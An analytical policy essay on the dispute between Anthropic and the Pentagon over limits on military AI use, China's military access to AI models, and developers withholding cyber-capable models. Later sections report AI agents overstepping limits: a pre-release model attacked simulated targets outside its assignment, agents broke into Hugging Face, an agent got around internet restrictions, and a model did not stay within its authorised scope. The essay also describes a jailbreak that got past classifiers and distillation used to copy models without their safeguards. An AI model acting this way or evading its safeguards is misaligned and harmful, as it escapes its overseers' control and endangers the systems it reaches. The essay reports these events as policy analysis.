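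Such a clause would put only modest pressure on Anthropic, which earns little of its revenue from government agencies. A smaller developer with mostly government customers could hardly refuse it. Anthropic would face more pressure if the clause also bound cloud companies and contractors, because they might drop a model they could not offer on the required terms.

A clause that also barred models from refusing lawful requests would affect how developers train them and could remove safeguards that many agencies want. A health agency that studies dangerous viruses needs fewer refusals than an office that answers letters from the public, so a single standard would suit one of them badly.

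Congress could override both the Pentagon's memorandum and the courts' readings of the statutes. It often changes such rules through the annual defence authorisation act, which is how it created section 3252. In the act for fiscal 2027 or a later year, it could state that an openly declared contract term is not a supply-chain risk, or it could authorise the exclusion of any supplier that restricts lawful military use. A narrower Senate bill, mentioned by The Vanguard USA, covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. It could give Congress better evidence about refusals and failures but would not decide who sets the limits.

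Joel Thayer of AFPI, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, agrees with Judge Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he objects that her decision gives too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. Congress could meet both concerns by requiring such suppliers to guarantee continuity, for example by giving a year's notice before withdrawing a model, while letting them state limits when they sign a contract. The Pentagon could then plan around those limits, and the supplier could not add new ones during a war.

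### How each outcome would affect the life of a limit

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that restricts military use risks exclusion from all Pentagon work, even if its motive is honest. The risk may be greater for trained refusals than for contract terms, because Judge Katsas based his reading of "manipulate" on what Anthropic had trained Claude to do. A cautious company might therefore move its limits out of the model and into the contract. On a classified network, it would then have to rely on the customer's honesty to uphold limits that the model used to enforce.

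The two courts have made punishment more likely but smaller. Suppose that before the rulings a developer faced a one-in-four chance of a punishment costing $2 billion, an expected cost of $500 million. If the D.C. Circuit's decision doubled the chance to one in two, but Judge Lin's confined the damage to Pentagon work worth $400 million, the expected cost would fall to $200 million. On these made-up figures, keeping its limits would cost a large company with mostly civilian customers less than before, even though the government had won the latest case. A developer that sold mainly to defence contractors would benefit little from Judge Lin's ruling and would probably give in sooner.

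If the full court adopted Henderson's view, the government could not use the present statutes to exclude a developer for an openly stated limit. The developer would still lose the contract, because the January memorandum would remain. Developers could then keep their limits for about as long as they could do without the Pentagon's money. The limits would also be easier to defend if a developer declared them before the military came to depend on its model.

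If Anthropic won on procedure alone, very little might change. In Hesai's case, the court sent the designation back to the Pentagon without cancelling it. If Anthropic won the same remedy, Hegseth could give the company notice, read its reply and designate it again with a fuller explanation. Anthropic would gain some months and perhaps a chance to negotiate.

Of the four tools, only compulsion could override a limit while the developer still objected. If an order under the Defense Production Act succeeded, the developer could no longer choose to lose the Pentagon's business rather than accept its terms, and every developer with a model the military badly wanted would have to plan for such an order. The developers with the best models would be the most exposed, since a state has little reason to compel a company whose product it can replace.

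## What China's military gets from its AI companies

An American developer could fight an order to hand over its model, and might win. A Chinese developer has far less chance of refusing its government, so some Americans fear that limits on the Pentagon's use of AI models give China an advantage. The fear is justified only if China's armed forces can get their country's best models and use them well, and if American limits hold back the U.S. military in the same uses.

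### What the Chinese state can require

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One aim is to have civilian firms compete for contracts that state-owned arms makers used to win almost automatically.

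The policy relies heavily on incentives. Officials offer subsidies and tax breaks to companies that adapt civilian products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. McFaul and colleagues add that a small public contract can lead to secret ones with higher profit margins. Many companies therefore do not have to be ordered to sell to the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

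The state also has legal powers over companies that hesitate. The US Department of Homeland Security reads China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 as compelling all Chinese firms to support and assist the state, according to The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025). That is a rival government's reading, reported by a partisan outlet, and a duty to help intelligence agencies doesn't obviously include writing targeting software for the army. China's national defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation. The wording of these laws may matter less than the courts, since a Chinese company could hardly expect to sue the defence ministry and win, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon in California. Outsiders might also never hear of a Chinese company that quietly stalled.

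The PLA can get many of the models it wants without any of these powers. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the parameters of many of their models, so it can run them without asking the companies. Training the models to refuse military requests would not stop it either. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a user can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

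The law would matter more if China's best models stopped being open. The same committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If it did, the PLA might get models that no foreign army could download, and a developer's consent, or the state's power to override it, would become important.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the firms in between

The PLA's procurement documents are the best evidence that it wants these models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, describes requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups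 of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration".

China's military can use DeepSeek's models without the company's help, so a request for one doesn't show that DeepSeek was involved. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents that called for DeepSeek-based tools within six months. Private companies won most of the contracts to build them. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware firm whose machines run mainly on Huawei's chips. Such firms can take a published model, adapt it and install it on military computers themselves.

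Claims about DeepSeek's own conduct rest much more on American officials. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that the company sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government has labelled a Chinese military company. It also says it is "highly likely" that DeepSeek unlawfully copied American models. These allegations would not show that DeepSeek builds weapons, even if they were true.

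Access to the best models also does not mean that the PLA runs them. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures, using models listed as DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The names indicate 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion. The DeepSeek model was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. If so, it was partly American and well below the best model China had.

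### What contract notices can show

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the notices, and checked some of the model's work by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include drones, virtual reality and smart manufacturing as well as language models. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two.

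Nearly three quarters of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But their contracts were worth about $170,000 on average, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies, so they received only about 26% of the disclosed value. The leading state-owned supplier, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to iFlytek, was the only company outside the state sector to win at least 20. Military-civil fusion has thus brought in many new suppliers without displacing the old ones. The split is approximate because it relies on what companies reported about themselves, and Chinese firms can hide state ties.

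Awards rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in records from 2020, but it used a different sample, so the two studies' counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

The public notices that gave a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year. A 2020 CSET study estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The notices therefore account for about a sixth of the spending, or less if it has grown since. The rest may be in classified contracts, where an army would also put its most sensitive work.

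The PLA has requested a wider range of AI than it is known to have bought. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counteract American satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system.

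For those two years, CSET found fewer than a third as many awards as requests. That ratio isn't a success rate, because the PLA may not publish every award and some notices from early 2023 are missing. Still, many requests may never become contracts. Contracts may also fail to produce working systems, or the systems may go unused, and the notices don't show whether either happened.

They could understate how advanced the PLA is, because some programmes may be secret. They could also overstate it, because DeepSeek was fashionable in 2025 and an officer seeking money had good reason to name it in the application.

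### Whether China's systems work

Some of the strongest doubts about China's military AI come from within its own security forces. Researchers from the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, wrote that Chinese military models mostly answer questions and generate text, and that they lag well behind foreign ones, according to Segye Ilbo's *中 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져*, a Korean account of South China Morning Post reporting. Offensive uses in real combat were still exploratory. The researchers also judged that the Chinese military had too few AI specialists, and that those it hired from industry often knew little about war.

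These researchers were recommending that China do more, so they had a reason to stress its weaknesses. Chinese state television, which has the opposite incentive, reported that the air force uses an AI planning system in large exercises to help select targets, divide up firepower and order the attacks. It said the system had coordinated strikes by more than 100 tactical units. An exercise is stronger evidence than a contract, but the PLA chose the conditions and nobody has published an error rate.

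Cheung and Lau found similar divisions over DeepSeek, whose adoption they call "nascent". Experts at the National University of Defence Technology praised it for running on modest Chinese chips, while other military researchers complained of unstable outputs, including overly aggressive target assignments, and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. Some of this research is shaky. Experts at an artillery academy, for example, considered R1 too large for small drones and recommended the "more compact" V3, although DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of parameters.

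Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA hopes decision-support software will compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This hope gives the PLA a strong motive to adopt AI but also a reason to expect trouble, because weak officers are less likely to notice when the software is wrong. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, whereas the Pentagon has used Maven and Claude in real operations and can learn from the systems' mistakes. This advantage could shrink if good simulations can adequately replace combat data.

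McFaul and Bresnick conclude that there is "little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI. The armed-police researchers think it is well behind. Both can be right, because an army that starts well behind can still buy quickly. China's access to capable models is well documented, but there is little proof that it can use them well.

### Models that China downloads, copies or uses under false names

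Meta's Llama shows how a developer's restrictions can bind its own government but not a rival. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* examines how, in 2024, researchers with ties to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence. Meta's licence then forbade military use by anyone, including the United States. The Pentagon had reason to comply because it has lawyers and suppliers to consider. The Chinese researchers downloaded the model anyway, and Meta could not stop them.

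This is probably the clearest case of an American restriction that limited only the American side, and the United States still lost little by it. ChatBIT's base model was weak even by 2024 standards, and the Pentagon could buy better ones. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024, within days of the first reports about ChatBIT.

A Chinese organisation can also use distillation to copy a model whose weights were never released. It asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. It can then run the copy on its own computers. Anthropic, whose models are among those copied, warns that the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

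Chinese military researchers widely use the output of US AI models to train their own systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some of which the Jamestown Foundation had compiled (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

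The evidence is fairly strong because the researchers described these methods in their own publications. But both American models were old or small, and not every example involved copying from the United States. For example, the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, but the report does not identify an American model as the source.

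More serious claims about the newest models come mostly from interested parties. ThePrint reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, of attacks aimed at copying its models. Anthropic linked Alibaba to the largest campaign, which involved 151 million queries according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found the same kind of copying through networks of fraudulent accounts. Moonshot denies having built Kimi K3 this way, and a Chinese government statement translated by CSET rejects the American accusations.

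Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check its claims because it alone holds most of the account records. Even if the claims are true, a laboratory can copy an American model only after gaining access to it, so copying alone would tend to keep China some distance behind.

American developers already refuse many Chinese customers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls. Yet *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes two military projects by users in China. One user posed as an American defence supplier and used Claude to draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system. The other wrote roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for attacking air defences, and the software's standard scenario at one point contained 12 targets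 in Taiwan. Anthropic linked that user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, but did not claim that the PLA had deployed the software.

Such users presumably chose Claude over a Chinese model because it was better or more convenient. Until Anthropic found them, its ban on Chinese customers at most slowed them down. Its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude did not affect what Chinese users could do with the model or give China anything new to copy.

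### Whether American limits cover the same uses

The table compares what the PLA wants from AI, based on its procurement documents, with the two uses Anthropic still refused to allow the Pentagon when the negotiations failed.

| What PLA units have requested | Would Anthropic's two bans stop the Pentagon from doing it? |
|---|---|
| Translation, information extraction and document drafting | No |
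| Analysis of images, flight paths and foreign news | No |
| Finding ships, submarines and satellites | No |
| Cyber attack | No |
| Advice to commanders on plans and targets | No, if a person decides on each strike |
| Psychological operations | No, unless they rely on mass surveillance of Americans |
| Control of drone groups | Only if the drones choose and strike targets without a human decision |
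| Surveillance of populations | Only mass surveillance of Americans |

The bans therefore cover only a small part of what the PLA is known to want. They would cover more if Anthropic's terms were as broad as Emil Michael has described, but his account does not match the terms in dispute at the end. Either way, the Pentagon has other suppliers.

Domestic surveillance adds little to a country's military strength, whether in China or the United States. iFlytek helped build a mass voice-recognition system for the Chinese state and played a key part in surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. Such a system can strengthen the Communist Party's hold on power, but it would not help China fight the US Navy.

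Autonomous drones are a more serious concern. China could gain if groups of drones that pick their own targets became decisive in a war over Taiwan and every leading American developer refused to help build them. Neither condition holds now. It is unclear from the PLA's request for control of more than 80 aircraft whether a person would approve each strike, and language models still perform poorly in experiments that resemble this work. But a developer that defends its ban should be ready to explain what it would do if both conditions came true.

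The Pentagon's removal of Claude affected far more of the uses in the table than the bans did, because it also applied to permitted uses. If American forces lost time to China in 2026, the months staff spent moving to other models are a more likely cause than the bans.

### Chips, weapons and the speed of adoption

China's access to computing power affects nearly every use on that list. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that the United States still has much more computing power for AI than China, mainly because of US chip export controls. Chinese companies have accessed Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and the US Commerce Department has issued a rule to stop this.

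The PLA also tries to get chips directly. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Those chips would fill seven eight-chip servers, enough to adapt and run models but far too few to train a leading one. C4ADS may have seen only a small part of the total purchases.

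Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but some evidence supports his view. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). McFaul and Bresnick reply that other units still ask for Nvidia chips. They add that Huang overlooks the PLA's indirect use of American chips, through models that commercial laboratories train on them.

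If they are right, export policy affects China's military AI far more than any American developer's terms do. In December 2025, while Michael was negotiating with Amodei, the administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under licence. Those sales could improve the models behind most of the PLA's requests, while Anthropic's bans could at most deny the Pentagon two uses of one company's model.

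Sam Bresnick of CSET is less confident about what American restrictions can achieve. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview excerpted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, that the range of technology reaching the PLA points to America's "limited ability" to constrain its modernisation. He and McFaul still favour strengthening the chip restrictions, which is consistent with his doubts because controls can slow the PLA's modernisation without stopping it.

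AI is also a small part of military power. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues could put a value on are worth less than 0.2% of that a year, and even CSET's older estimate of total AI spending would be only about 1%. Software can matter far more than its price suggests if it makes missiles and ships more effective, but China would still need the missiles and ships. Jackie Deal, the consultancy's founder, sees the danger in two decades of Chinese rearmament, which began long before any AI developer restricted the Pentagon. Total American military spending was still almost three times China's in 2025, at $954 billion against $336 billion.

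Andrew Lohn of CSET goes further in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) and argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee any military benefit. A state needs a "theory of victory", an account of how a better model would lead to a better result in war. The Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic lacks such an account, because officials have not explained which contest with China the two forbidden uses would help the United States win.

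The PLA may be able to try new tools faster than the US military. Its deadlines of three to six months allow it to test a tool, abandon it and order another within a year. In the United States, military software must first obtain an Authorization to Operate, a security approval that CSET calls a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly, despite decades of attempted reform. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because its deadlines are mostly for prototypes and the American approval covers systems that people will use.

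The Pentagon's experience with GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, suggests that a lack of access to models isn't what holds American forces back. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, so staff had a leading model while Anthropic was still negotiating. An official who complained about the platform months later wanted better connections to other software, which the Pentagon could have provided without any concession from Anthropic.

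## Capabilities held back because they are dangerous

Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses of models that almost anyone could buy. In April 2026, however, it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public while letting parts of the US government use it. Anthropic claimed that Mythos could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker (zero-days) in every major operating system and web browser, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). A state can gain from such withholding if its agencies have the model and its rivals do not.

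### How US agencies got Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The first members were 12 named partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and about 40 unnamed organisations. Before giving any of them access, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026).

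The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had been among the first briefed on Mythos but still could not use it on 21 April, Axios reported. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, was already using it, according to two people quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

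Most Glasswing members scanned their own systems, but Axios could not establish whether the NSA did the same. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported in June that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there. A person close to the arrangement said the model would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA confirmed the report, and it is unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation. Offensive work would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because its terms for the Pentagon already allowed it.

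One claim about Mythos's power is doubtful. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defence editor later cited a US official as saying that Warner had misunderstood an authorised security test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

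The NSA's interest in attacking foreign systems can also conflict with Glasswing's purpose, because any repair may close a flaw that the agency was using. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. But finding flaws is now faster than checking, disclosing and patching them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A head start of a few months therefore protects a country only to the extent that its engineers can patch the flaws in time, and a stolen list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

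### Washington's say over who else got it

Anthropic chose the first members, but in late April the White House opposed its plan to admit about 70 more organisations, an official told Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. They cite a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. Neither side published figures, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

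On 2 June, about five weeks later, Anthropic admitted roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after consulting the government. It isn't known why the administration changed its mind or whether officials rejected any names. ComplexDiscovery relays a report that the new members included NATO and organisations in Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and several European countries. Britain already had access through its AI Security Institute. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was to be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Allies were getting the model later than American agencies, on terms that Anthropic had worked out with Washington.

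A longer access list protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If each list member had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200.

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to such models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.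 Trump refused to sign it in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, which the NSA helps organise, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It has no rule for cases where the NSA would rather leave a flaw unfixed for its own use.

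### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after saying it was not imposing a licence, the administration used export controls to much the same effect. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

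The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, adds that the White House reportedly feared Chinese access to Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the claim about this motive comes from anonymous sources.

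A jailbreak of Fable 5 is worrying because its underlying model is the one Anthropic restricts as Mythos 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers read each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, so a user who gets slightly past them usually reaches only routine work. A narrow jailbreak can unlock one harmful task, but a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them and give any member of the public much of what Glasswing's members have.

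By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique was minor. It got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order withheld nothing that Chinese hackers couldn't get from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

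The government could reply that Fable 5 had been public for only three days and nobody knew whether a worse jailbreak would follow. That would justify caution about Fable 5, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off Mythos 5's trusted American users, who already had the capability that the jailbreak was supposed to expose. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although one source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. This is the clearest reported case of an American security agency losing a dangerous capability, and it resulted from the government's own order, while Anthropic wanted to supply it.

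On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

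OpenAI restricted a model without being ordered to. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The executive order's scheme was voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to take part because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models.

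### Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI's next large model, GPT-6 Astra, raised the same problem. OpenAI says that, under its own safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching this level, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

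On 1 September Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company planned to release it widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*), and later extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them.

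The NSA may well be among them, since it assesses such models under the June order, but testing a model is different from using it in operations. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they signed a new agreement, and neither side has announced one.

Everyone else gets a version of Astra that is meant to refuse forbidden requests. It refused 91.5% of them in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also needs to monitor accounts and limit the riskier ones, as it says it does.

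OpenAI has a commercial interest in this arrangement. Fortune reports that the company treats sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and calling a function too dangerous for ordinary customers can make it more attractive to banks and governments. But there is also evidence of the danger from the UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models. It found that a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment.

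### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI has also held models back from everyone. During a cyber test in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August after tightening the rules for training environments.

A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which they operated software tools. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,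 and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon that same week, on 30 September, but restricted early access, so not every customer immediately had an alternative. It is unclear whether OpenAI lost the lead because of its caution. It had already lost first place on one index, by Artificial Analysis, where GPT-6 Astra was tied for first on 7 September but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, led by the end of the month. GPT-6.1 Astra would not have reached the public until October. It might have regained the lead, but nobody outside OpenAI has published scores for it.

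A two-week pause would be almost impossible to detect. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by roughly half a point in two weeks, while the uncertainty range for a single model can be three points. The best score takes about 11 weeks to rise that much, so the effect of a shorter delay would be smaller than the range. Sales figures might reveal a shorter delay, but they would measure the firm's lead rather than the country's.

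Anthropic and Google, both American companies, benefited most directly from whatever OpenAI lost. In late November, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by 18 points on Artificial Analysis's index. That lead can't be safely compared with September's because the index's method changed, but it does not suggest that China had caught up during OpenAI's pauses.

The Pentagon, an OpenAI customer, also went without GPT-6.1 Astra, but it lost little because a model that acts outside its authorised scope is of limited use to an army. Shelving the model also prevents foreign laboratories from copying its answers through a public service. The risk to the United States would grow if the pauses became long enough for Chinese developers to catch up, or if OpenAI fixed the fault and still withheld the model from the US government.

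### Proposals for common restraint

Competitors may overtake a developer that pauses alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

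Embedded evaluators are the most useful check in any of these proposals. An evaluator inside a company could notice a large training run that the company had promised not to start, whereas an outside tester sees only the models the company submits. How well this works would depend on who appoints the evaluators and whether they may report what they see. Coordinating the pace of development is harder, because self-interest and competition law both discourage voluntary pledges. Anthropic also had less to lose than most from a common pace, since it was already close to the lead.

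The White House accord of 29 September carries no penalties and relies mainly on outside auditors. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety procedures without learning whether it is racing, because the accord sets no standard for how fast companies develop AI.

Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it relies on what each chooses to report. To verify a pause, each side would need to see how the other was using its largest data centres.

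Trump objects to slowing down at all. When he refused to sign the draft order in May, he said he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). In September he promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported, and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

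His objection is strongest against a long halt that only Americans observe. In Gan's model, where one country trails the other by six months, the follower caught up after the leader had stopped for a year. The objection is weak against a two-week pause, and his own administration took the best public American model offline for 18 days in June. Pausing to fix a specific fault also differs from slowing the whole industry, although the same company may call for both.

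### Two kinds of withholding

The table compares Anthropic's limits on military use with the restrictions that developers place on dangerous capabilities.

| | Limits on military use | Restrictions on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who objects | The Pentagon, which wants the limits removed | The White House, when access widens or safeguards seem weak; organisations and allies left out |
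| Who can supply a substitute | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others, to the Pentagon | Any developer that catches up, to anyone, including attackers |
| How long it lasts | Anthropic's two bans date from 2024 and remain in force | Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months |

The government punished Anthropic for limiting what officials could do with Claude, then pressed the company to limit what other people could do with Mythos and Fable 5. These positions are consistent if the administration wants to decide for itself who uses powerful models and for what. Anthropic's position is also consistent. It accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process, but it doesn't accept that the government may dictate the terms on which Anthropic sells its models.

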